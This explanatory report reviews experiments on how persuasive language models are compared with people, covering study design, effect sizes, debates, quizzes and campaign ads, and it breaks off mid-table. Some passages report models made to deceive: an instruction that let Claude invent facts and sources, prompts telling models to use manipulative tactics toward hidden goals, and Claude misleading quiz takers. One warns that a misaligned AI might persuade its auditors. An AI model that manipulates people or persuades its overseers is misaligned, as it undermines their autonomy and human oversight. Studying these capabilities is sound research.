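# How persuasive are language models? The experiments and how AI ethics and AI safety researchers read them

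## What do these experiments measure, and who is reading them?

Since 2023, researchers have run randomized experiments to measure how much text from language models changes people's minds. They have tested effects on policy opinions, voting preferences, charitable donations and belief in conspiracy theories, and some have compared the models with human persuaders. In these experiments, persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication. Researchers usually measure that change against a control group of similar people whom nobody tried to persuade.

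A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that learns to predict the next word in a sequence by training on very large quantities of text, mostly from the internet. Developers then train it further on particular tasks and adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes. To make the model persuade, a researcher writes an instruction, or prompt, that tells it to argue for a particular position.

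### The standard experiment

Many studies follow the same basic procedure as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Participants pass a short writing test and read a consent form, which tells them that they may talk with an AI model. Those who continue have given informed consent, which means they agreed to take part after learning what the research involves. They receive a randomly chosen political issue, rate their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explain their view in their own words.

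The researchers also assign the treatment at random. Some participants chat with a model that argues for a set position, some read a single message from a model, and a control group has no persuasive conversation. A chat lasts two to ten turns, each made up of one message and one reply. Everyone then rates the same statements again. At the end of the session, the researchers debrief participants by explaining what they did and why, and correcting any deception.

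Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a gap between their second ratings is evidence that the treatment had an effect. A change within one group would be weaker evidence, since people may answer differently the second time because the questions made them think or because they moved the slider carelessly.

Many studies therefore use an active control, a comparison group that also has a conversation or reads a text, but on an unrelated topic. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots influence opinions, the control group chatted about travel. Six of the test's twelve topics concerned interactions between people and chatbots, so chatting with one about any subject could have changed participants' answers. An active control still leaves some distortions, though. Participants who notice a chatbot pushing a view may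 report the answer the researchers seem to want, while those chatting about travel feel no such pressure.

Readers also need to check what "control" means in each study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave all three groups the same persuasive chatbot and varied only what people learned about it. The control group received no disclosure, so comparing the other groups with it measures the effect of the disclosure, not of the conversation.

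Most of the larger studies are preregistered, which means the researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. A big dataset allows hundreds of comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. Preregistration shows readers which comparisons the researchers chose in advance. Researchers can still make others, and careful researchers label those as exploratory or post hoc.

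Participants who quit halfway can bias a randomized experiment, for instance if a pushy chatbot drives away the people who disagree with it most. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after being assigned to a group, at somewhat different rates in different groups. The researchers reran their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

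### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people rate how much they agree with the statement "The city should make all buses free." Half of them then chat with a model that argues for free buses, and the other half chat with a model about cooking. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Share above 50 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 50 | 58 | 61% |
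| Active control | 50 | 51 | 51% |

The persuasive group's rating rose by 8 points, but the control group's rose by 1 without hearing any argument about buses. The effect is the difference between the two groups' second ratings, 58 − 51 = 7 percentage points on the 0–100 scale.

Researchers express that shift in standard deviations by dividing it by the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how spread out they are. If the standard deviation is 28 points, the effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the persuasive group would then agree with free buses more than about 60 percent of the control group does.

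The table also yields a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of people above the midpoint, which is 61 percent in one group and 51 percent in the other. This difference comes from the same ratings as the 7 and is easy to confuse with it. A person who moves from 48 to 55 raises the share, while a person who moves from 10 to 40 does not. Conversations that move many people slightly across the midpoint can therefore produce a large change in the share and a small one on the scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, turned a five-point agreement scale into a yes-or-no measure of this sort, counting any degree of support as a yes and indifference as a no.

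With 500 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 7-point effect runs from about 3.5 to 10.5. With 100 in each group, it would run from just below zero to almost 15, so researchers could not rule out that the conversation had no effect. They can narrow the interval by adjusting for each person's first rating, since most of the variation in the second rating comes from what people already thought. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the interval for the larger experiment shrinks to roughly 5 to 9.

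Standard deviations allow a rough comparison between studies that use different scales, but they depend on who took part. Among people whose opinions vary less, with a standard deviation of 20, the same 7-point change would be 0.35 standard deviations. The average also doesn't show how the change is distributed, since every participant could have moved by 7 points, or a quarter of them by 28 and the rest not at all.

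### Why results are hard to compare

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled earlier experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and judged findings "rarely comparable across studies". Some of the experiments measured a change of attitude, others measured an intention or an action, and one asked people how effective a message seemed rather than testing whether it changed their minds. The pooled figure measures only the gap between the model and a human persuader, so a value of zero would mean that the two did equally well, even if both were very persuasive.

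The format also matters. Unlike a single fixed message, a chatbot can answer objections. It also writes more, so comparing the two formats partly means comparing how much people read. The static messages in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues ran to 200 words, while the chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in one study and 757 in the other.

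The experiments also differ in which humans they compare the models with. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited random online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers, and brought the debaters back after coaching. Out-persuading a random online worker is much easier than out-persuading a world-champion debater who has prepared for weeks. Chen and colleagues instead used campaign advertisements, because campaigns already use them. They criticized earlier studies for taking their estimates of human persuasiveness from separate experiments with different participants and settings. But they had to do the same for the minimum wage, because a technical fault had shown participants a blank page instead of the video. They reweighted the older data to match their new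 sample, which reduces the problem but cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

The experiments also differ in which position the model argues for. In some, it argues for the same position with everybody, including people who already agree and can't move much further toward it. In others, it always argues against the participant's own view. Researchers also choose the issues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose 60 on which an earlier study had found relatively strong persuasion. That suits a test of whether a warning weakens persuasion, but it gives a poor estimate of how persuasive chatbots are on politics in general.

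Most participants come from online platforms such as Prolific, where people take surveys for money. They have agreed to take part, and many studies require a minimum number of conversational turns. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that such designs measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place, but not how often such conversations would happen in ordinary use. Participants also usually give their second rating within minutes, while the arguments are fresh. Only a follow-up survey weeks or months later can show whether a change of mind lasts, and it misses participants who don't respond.

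Studies also differ in what people know about their conversation partner. Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did not learn whether they were talking to a human or an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) varied this knowledge by telling some readers that an AI had written a message, telling others that a human expert had, and giving the rest no label. People may also know that a chatbot is an AI without knowing that someone has instructed it to change their minds, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr built this difference into their design.

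### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one form of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which relies on open goals, relevant facts and sound reasons. Other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, does so in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

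Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential view, that manipulation is hidden influence, fits deception well but has trouble explaining nagging and guilt trips, which the victim will almost certainly notice. Some defenders answer that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, and that people who misread it may not think to resist.

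The standard experiment cannot settle such questions because its main outcome is a number on a scale. A participant might move 7 points towards free buses because the chatbot gave her accurate figures on traffic, invented a statistic, or made her feel selfish for owning a car, and her rating would be the same in each case. Researchers can read the transcripts and check the claims for accuracy, but a true claim can still mislead by omission. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice, since many conversations mix both.

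The prompts also make it harder to tell whether a study measures rational persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a prompt that tells the model to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. The result could count as rational persuasion under a definition based only on the arguments, but not under one that requires the persuader to be open about its goals, even if every fact is correct.

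To study manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants changed their beliefs or behavior. They called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because people may change their beliefs with or without being manipulated. In one condition, they told the model to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without mentioning the tactics and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favored one side. Research ethics also limits what such experiments can measure, because manipulation matters most when it leads people to act against their own interests, and experimenters may not cause serious harm to measure it.

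### The two groups of readers

AI ethics readers are scholars and commentators who judge AI mainly by the wrongs it involves today, such as deception, lack of consent and unequal power. Much of their research appears at two conferences founded in 2018, on AI, ethics and society and on fairness, accountability and transparency. When they read a persuasion experiment, they tend to look first at how the researchers and the chatbot treated the participants, and at who benefits from the influence.

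AI safety readers are researchers, laboratories and public bodies who judge AI mainly by what its growing capabilities could lead to, including severe misuse and loss of human control. They publish more through company laboratories, research institutes and preprints. Many read the same experiment as a measurement of a capability, and want to know whether newer models will be more persuasive and how a hostile user, or a model with its own aims, could use that capability.

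Some evidence suggests that these tendencies are real. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that ethics research focuses more on injustice and tangible harm, and safety research more on anticipated risks from capabilities. They had a language model score how far each paper dealt with the other field, and classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. That class includes technical papers that never mention the other field, so the figure doesn't necessarily indicate hostility. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced who writes papers with whom and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stay within one field. Both studies had to sort papers into ethics and safety before comparing them, which makes them more likely to find two separate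 camps.

Many people who study AI persuasion don't fit neatly into either AI ethics or AI safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an ethics work by its title, notes that safety researchers increasingly study manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, build on philosophical work about autonomy, and the company also used their method for its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Velez and colleagues are political scientists, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, funded their work. In the introduction to their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, warn that persuasive AI could favor whoever has access to the most powerful systems, and that a misaligned AI might persuade the people who audit it.

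## Can a message written by a model persuade as well as one written by a person?

In the first experiments, participants read one short message or article, typically 150 to 300 words long, and then rated how much they agreed with its main claim. Researchers ran these experiments between late 2021 and early 2024, using GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first three generations of Claude. The models' texts usually persuaded readers about as well as texts written by people.

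Newer models have done better than the ones in these studies. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that charity appeals by GPT-4.5 did better than appeals by laypeople and by writers with a background in behavioral science. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI also out-persuades human experts in written conversation. The early studies remain useful because later ones build on their methods, and because they are usually summarized as showing that AI is as persuasive as humans, which is more than their data support.

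### Models against ordinary writers

In late 2022, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans for *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), and first posted the results in February 2023. They asked GPT-3, and later GPT-3.5, to write a 200- to 250-word message supporting a policy. They gave the same instruction to online workers who already supported the policy, and promised $100 for the most persuasive one. Some participants read a model's message that another person had picked as the best of five. The control group read about an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing.

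The table shows how far each kind of message raised support compared with the control group, in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Policy | Model's message | Layperson's message | Model's message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four other policies, such as a carbon tax | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

These effects are small but typical of political persuasion. Some of the change came from people who already leaned towards the policy. In an exploratory analysis, the model's messages moved a person whose support started at 80 about 3 points more than a person who started at 20, while the human messages showed no such pattern.

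The two kinds of messages seem to have persuaded people in different ways. Readers thought the model's messages came from authors who were better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human messages from authors who were more distinctive and more inclined to tell stories. Pronouns such as "I" made up 0.66 percent of the words in the human messages and 0.01 percent in the model's. Bai and colleagues found some statistical signs that readers' impressions contributed to the persuasion, but warn that this type of analysis is poor at identifying causes.

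Anthropic, which develops Claude, made a similar comparison in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), mainly to test whether newer models were more persuasive than older ones. It chose 28 topics on which few people have fixed opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side. Three people wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim. Five Claude models did the same under four instructions, one of which allowed them to make up facts and sources. The study had 3,832 participants, and readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument.

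Each generation of models scored higher than the one before, among both the small, cheap models and the large ones. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. The instruction that allowed the model to make things up produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Anthropic averaged the results across all four instructions, so its reported scores probably understate how persuasive a model can be with the best one.

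The control condition in this study was weak. Participants read arguments against settled facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings. This makes careless answering an unlikely explanation for the results. Participants may still have changed their other ratings out of politeness towards the researchers, and the control would probably miss this, because few people would deny a settled fact to be polite. The comparison between models is more reliable, because politeness should raise all their scores about equally. But it covers only five models, which differed in both size and training, and *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found that size alone adds little to the persuasiveness of single messages.

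### Models against propagandists and consultants

Online workers are not professional persuaders, even with $100 at stake, but *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3's writing with real propaganda. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. They gave the model a sentence or two containing the original's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. In December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, 8,221 Americans rated the main claims, some after reading an article on the topic and some without reading one.

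Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4 percent agreed with the claim, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's articles and 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda. These increases of 19 and 23 percentage points are not directly comparable to the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues measured, because they are increases in the share of people who agree, whereas Bai and colleagues measured shifts on a scale. The claims were also more obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, and a reader with no prior knowledge may well accept what an article reports.

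Several of the claims were false or debatable, so the experiment could have misinformed participants. The researchers obtained informed consent and told participants afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain falsehoods. One ethics board at Stanford reviewed the risks to participants and another reviewed the risks to society. Bai and colleagues decided on ethical grounds not to test misinformation.

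For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight professional political consultants, who wrote 18 messages for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote messages for the same six positions, either without a role or while playing a partisan Democrat or Republican. The experiment ran in late 2023 with 4,955 Americans, about half from each party. They read one message on each issue, except for a control group, which read none.

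The researchers thought GPT-4 might be more persuasive if it wrote as a member of the reader's own party, since people are more easily persuaded by those who resemble them. On a 0–100 scale, these messages were 1.2 points more persuasive than GPT-4's plain messages when they argued for the statements and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against them, but neither difference was significant. Readers identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 percent of the time, so poor imitation may explain the result.

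GPT-4 did better than the consultants only on right-leaning positions. When it wrote in the style of the reader's own party, it beat them by 6.7 points arguing that elections are rigged, 4.9 points arguing for deportations and 5.9 points arguing against vaccine mandates. GPT-4 and the consultants did not differ significantly on the three left-leaning positions. The averages across issues don't show this left-right difference, because two of the three "for" positions lean right but only one of the "against" positions does.

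All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so length gives no sign that they tried less hard. But they may be worse at arguing against their own convictions, and Republican consultants might have done better. The left-leaning results are therefore the fairer test, and in those GPT-4 roughly matched professionals writing for their own side. Each position had only three human messages, so one weak message could account for much of a gap. Hackenburg and colleagues add that consultants often work in groups, over weeks or months, and may be more used to writing slogans and speeches than messages of 8 to 12 sentences.

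### What "not significantly different" means

When researchers report that two kinds of messages are "not significantly different", they mean that their data don't rule out a difference of zero. Other differences may be just as compatible with the data, and the confidence interval shows which ones.

In the smoking experiment, the model's messages moved readers 0.26 points more than the human messages did, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.60 to 2.12. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is wide compared with the human messages' effect of 3.36 points. If that effect is treated as exact, the model could have been anywhere from about half as persuasive as the human writers to about 60 percent more persuasive. In the weapons experiment, the interval ran from −1.74 to 0.70.

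To show that two kinds of messages are equally persuasive, researchers need to decide in advance the largest gap they would count as negligible, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Both intervals would fit within a margin of 3 points but not 1 point, and 3 points is about as large as the entire effect of reading a message.

Bai and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. "No difference" fitted about 25 times better than "some difference" in the smoking experiment and 23 times better in the weapons experiment. These numbers depend on how large a difference the second hypothesis allows for. A hypothesis that includes large gaps fits an observed gap of 0.26 points badly, but a hypothesis of a half-point gap would fit almost as well as "no difference". The Bayes factors are therefore good evidence against a big difference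 between the model and the laypeople, but weak evidence against a small one.

A noisy experiment is more likely to find no significant difference, because its confidence intervals are wider. Anthropic had three people read each argument and rate their agreement with its claim before and after on a seven-point scale, and most ratings stayed the same or rose by one. Its finding of no significant difference between Claude 3 Opus and human writers is compatible with the two being equally persuasive, but doesn't demonstrate that they are.

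In the propaganda study, a small change to the sample altered the conclusion. GPT-3's articles initially produced 3.9 percentage points less agreement than the originals. Goldstein and colleagues then removed two of the 18 GPT-3 articles because they didn't make the intended claim, which raised agreement from 43.5 to 45.6 percent. The remaining gap of 1.8 points was no longer significant, and the researchers concluded that GPT-3 was now as persuasive as the original propaganda. They also reported that, after they improved the model's instructions, the best of three articles on each topic reached 52.7 percent agreement, more than the originals. But they used the survey results to pick the best articles, and the highest of three noisy scores tends to be too high. A fair test would show the selected articles to new readers.

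Hölbling and colleagues pooled studies of models and human persuaders and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference, a result that needs the same caution.

A model can be useful to a propagandist even if it is less persuasive than a human writer, because it can produce far more text at little cost. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study, compared articles about the war in Ukraine that a Russian-backed website published before and after it started using AI. With AI, the website published much more without becoming less credible or persuasive to readers, Dolan (2025) reported for the news site PsyPost.

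### Do readers care who wrote the message?

Most participants in these experiments did not know that a model had written what they read. In the weapons experiment of late 2022, about 94 percent of those who read a model's message thought a human had written it. A year later, more than 22 percent of participants in the study with the consultants suspected that an AI had written what they read. But so did 25 percent of those who had read only human messages, so people had become more suspicious without getting better at telling AI messages from human ones.

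When readers know who wrote a message, they often prefer the human author. Palmer and Spirling (2024) collected arguments about US politics from online workers and a language model, and asked other people to judge which were stronger. The model's arguments did at least as well as the human ones when the judges didn't know the source, but judges who knew it favored the humans. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) describes a similar reversal in earlier research on vaccination. Readers rated AI-written messages above those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until they learned the sources, and then preferred the CDC's.

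Other experiments point the opposite way. In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (November 2025), the marketing researchers Zakary Tormala and Louise Lu describe four experiments in which everyone read the same argument against their own position. Participants who thought an AI had written it were more open to the argument, more willing to share it and less hostile to the other side than those who thought a person had. Tormala's explanation is that people see AI as well informed and unbiased, and don't think it is trying to persuade them. However, Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people judged news attributed to AI as negatively as news from sources on the opposing political side, and were no more willing to read it.

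The experiments may disagree partly because they compared AI with different human sources. An AI may seem neutral compared with a political opponent but untrustworthy compared with a public health agency. The experiments also measured different things, such as how strong an argument seemed or how willing people were to read it, rather than whether people changed their minds.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* directly measured how much AI-written messages changed people's minds. Its 1,601 participants read messages about little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes, and their views moved 9.7 points on average on a 0–100 scale. Messages labeled as the work of an expert AI moved people 1.0 point less than the same messages labeled as the work of a human policy expert, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points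 more. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label. The study could have missed a small effect, and a label without the word "expert" might work differently. But an AI can apparently persuade even readers who prefer human authors.

### What a single message leaves out

The writer of a single message has to guess which doubts matter to readers, who can't object or ask where a figure comes from. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its study and suggested that a back-and-forth exchange might be more persuasive. The single-message format also hinders human persuaders such as debaters and canvassers, who are used to answering the person in front of them.

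Outside an experiment, a model can add evidence and detail with almost no extra effort, but word limits take away this advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4 to write about 187 words, the average length of the consultants' messages, which makes the comparison of the writing fairer. With a looser limit, the models that Bai and colleagues tested wrote an average of 237 words and the human writers 200. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a propagandist could also show people many differently worded articles with the same message, whereas their participants read only one on each topic.

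Interaction does not necessarily make a message more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with messages customized to the reader and with exchanges designed to make people think an issue through. Neither alternative was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

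## Do models persuade better than people in live conversation?

Live conversation lets both sides answer objections, and since late 2023 researchers have compared models with people in text chats. The first human persuaders were online workers paid a flat fee, but by 2026 they included world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. GPT-4 did about as well as ordinary people, and better when it had personal data about its opponent. In the largest series of contests so far, models from 2024 to 2026 were more persuasive than every group of people they faced, including debaters who had prepared for weeks.

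### GPT-4 in structured debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 online debates with 900 people in the United States between December 2023 and April 2024. Participants debated either GPT-4 or each other on one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They first rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The software then assigned them a side at random and gave them four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

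The experiment varied three things independently (a 2 × 2 × 3 design). The opponent was either GPT-4 or a person. The opponent either did or did not see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topic was one on which people's opinions tend to be weak, moderate or strong. Each of the 12 combinations had 50 debates.

Salvi and colleagues used debates between two people who had no personal data about each other as the baseline. When GPT-4 had participants' personal data, their odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7 percent). Without the data, the odds were 21.9 percent higher, but the interval ran from 16.2 percent lower to 77.3 percent higher, so GPT-4 did not clearly differ from a human opponent. People who saw the data were slightly less persuasive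 than people who didn't, though this difference was also not significant. They had only a few minutes to read the information and work it into an argument.

### What "81 percent higher odds" means

Odds compare how likely something is to happen with how likely it is not to happen. Suppose 30 out of 100 people agree with their opponent after debating a human. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.2 percent gives 0.43 × 1.812, or about 0.78. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 0.78 ÷ 1.78, or about 0.44. So about 44 out of 100 people would agree after debating GPT-4, an increase of 14 percentage points.

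The next table shows how the increase depends on the baseline. The baselines in the first column are illustrative, and the intervals come from the confidence interval for the odds.

| Share agreeing after debating a human | Share agreeing after debating GPT-4 with personal data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 12–22% |
| 30% | 44% | 35–53% |
| 50% | 64% | 56–72% |
| 80% | 88% | 83–91% |

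The row that starts at 50 percent matches a figure that news reports often repeat. Salvi and colleagues report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64.4 percent of participants. A simpler analysis put its lead over human opponents at 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

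The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it, and many readers took this as evidence that AI makes personalized persuasion much more powerful. More than a year later, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) announced in *Author Correction* that a calculation error had produced this result. The corrected P-value is 0.07 instead of 0.04, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The estimate still favors personalization, with 48.7 percent higher odds, but the interval runs from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher. With only 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than ordinary people, but not how much the data contributed.

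In every condition except debates against GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move away from their opponent's position. They had just spent ten minutes arguing against that position, and putting a case into words can harden an opinion. Since every participant took part in a debate, the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing the opponent's arguments from the effect of making one's own. The comparison between opponents is more reliable, because participants argued for a side in all conditions.

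The human opponents had some disadvantages. They earned about $3.15 whether or not they persuaded anyone, and many had to defend a view they didn't hold. When Salvi and colleagues looked only at opponents who agreed with their assigned side, GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive, but the smaller sample left a very wide interval, from 6 to 367 percent higher odds. GPT-4 had a disadvantage too, since its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage and the human opponents wrote more. Participants also recognized it as an AI about three times out of four.

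### A quiz with money at stake

People might argue better if they were paid for succeeding. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this with a quiz. They recruited 1,242 people online and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 answered ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts. Of these, 180 took the quiz alone, and the rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

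For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful and might come from a person or an AI. They earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for. The quiz therefore measured choices with a small amount of money at stake, rather than ratings on a scale.

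Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answers and to 78.0 percent when humans did. It fell to 55.1 percent when Claude argued for the wrong answers and to 62.4 percent when humans did.

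These numbers don't necessarily mean that Claude is better at deceiving than at informing. Most people already knew or guessed the right answer, so a deceptive persuader had many more minds to change than a truthful one. Liu and colleagues suggest using questions hard enough that people working alone would get about half of them right.

A second experiment replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. DeepSeek had no significant lead over human persuaders overall or when arguing for right answers, but it beat them by 6.5 points when arguing for wrong ones. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the second experiment had no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the question types that both quizzes included.

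Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. Claude was about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question but lost about 1 point with each further question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and ended roughly level. The human persuaders' success rate stayed the same throughout.

The decline came mainly from questions on which the models argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had firmly rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Rejecting a wrong answer from a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance, but the pattern suggests that people learned to distrust a model they had caught being wrong. The quiz made it unusually easy to catch a model being wrong, because the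 persuader argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A chatbot that argues for a single political position may never say anything its listener can recognize as false.

### Why the 2025 average showed parity

Both contests are among the seven studies in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis, which covers 17,422 participants. They measured the gap between models and human persuaders in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The average gap was 0.02 in the models' favor, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 28 points, as in the invented example about buses, the models would lead by about half a point, and anything from 1.3 points behind to 2.6 points ahead would fit the data.

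This average combines very different comparisons. Seven of the twelve involved single messages, and only five involved conversations. Five of the twelve tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, including the comparison with Iranian and Russian propaganda. Two measured only how effective readers found a message about vaccination. The most recent model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, because the search for studies ended in May 2025.

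Hölbling and colleagues estimate that chance cannot explain about 76 percent of the variation in the studies' results. That much variation beyond chance suggests that the average is zero because models win some contests and lose others, not because models and humans are evenly matched everywhere.

There is some evidence, though it is thin, that models do better in conversations than in single messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of the variation between studies to the model, the format and the topic, and says this is why newer studies of live conversation find AI more persuasive than people. When Hölbling and colleagues tested each factor separately, none made a significant difference. When they put all three into one statistical model, it accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies, and conversations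 did much better than single messages.

However, as Hölbling and colleagues warn, that statistical model estimates six numbers from only twelve results, so it can fit them closely even if the factors don't matter. It also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4 once format and topic are held constant, which is hard to believe because Anthropic found newer models more persuasive than older ones. Researchers can test the effect of newer models more directly by repeating an old contest with newer models.

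### Newer models against campaign videos

Nearly half the participants in the meta-analysis came from one study, which compared an earlier Claude model with campaign advertisements and found no significant difference. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Across this experiment and a second one that November, they tested seven models with 19,145 participants.

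One group watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. Another group chatted with one of four models that argued for the same policy. Compared with an unrelated video, the campaign video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3 points. Each of the four models raised support more than the campaign video did.

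The models also seemed to beat an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9. This result is less reliable because the advertisement's figure comes from the earlier study and depends on how Chen and colleagues reweighted it. Without the reweighting, the advertisement's figure would be 9.7 points, and the models' lead would fall from 7.7 points to 3.9.

Even the immigration result doesn't show that the models argued better than the person in the video, who had a minute at most and couldn't respond to viewers. The comparison is useful for a campaign choosing between the two formats, if it can get voters to sit through a conversation. But it is weak evidence of whether a model would be more persuasive than a person who had the same amount of time.

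In the November experiment, Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 again, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. This time the models argued against each participant's existing view on both issues. The experiment had no human comparison, so the evidence that models beat advertisements comes from the August experiment. Averaged over both prompts, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least, as in August.

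But the prompt mattered a lot. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used an "information prompt" that told the model to rely on facts and evidence. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
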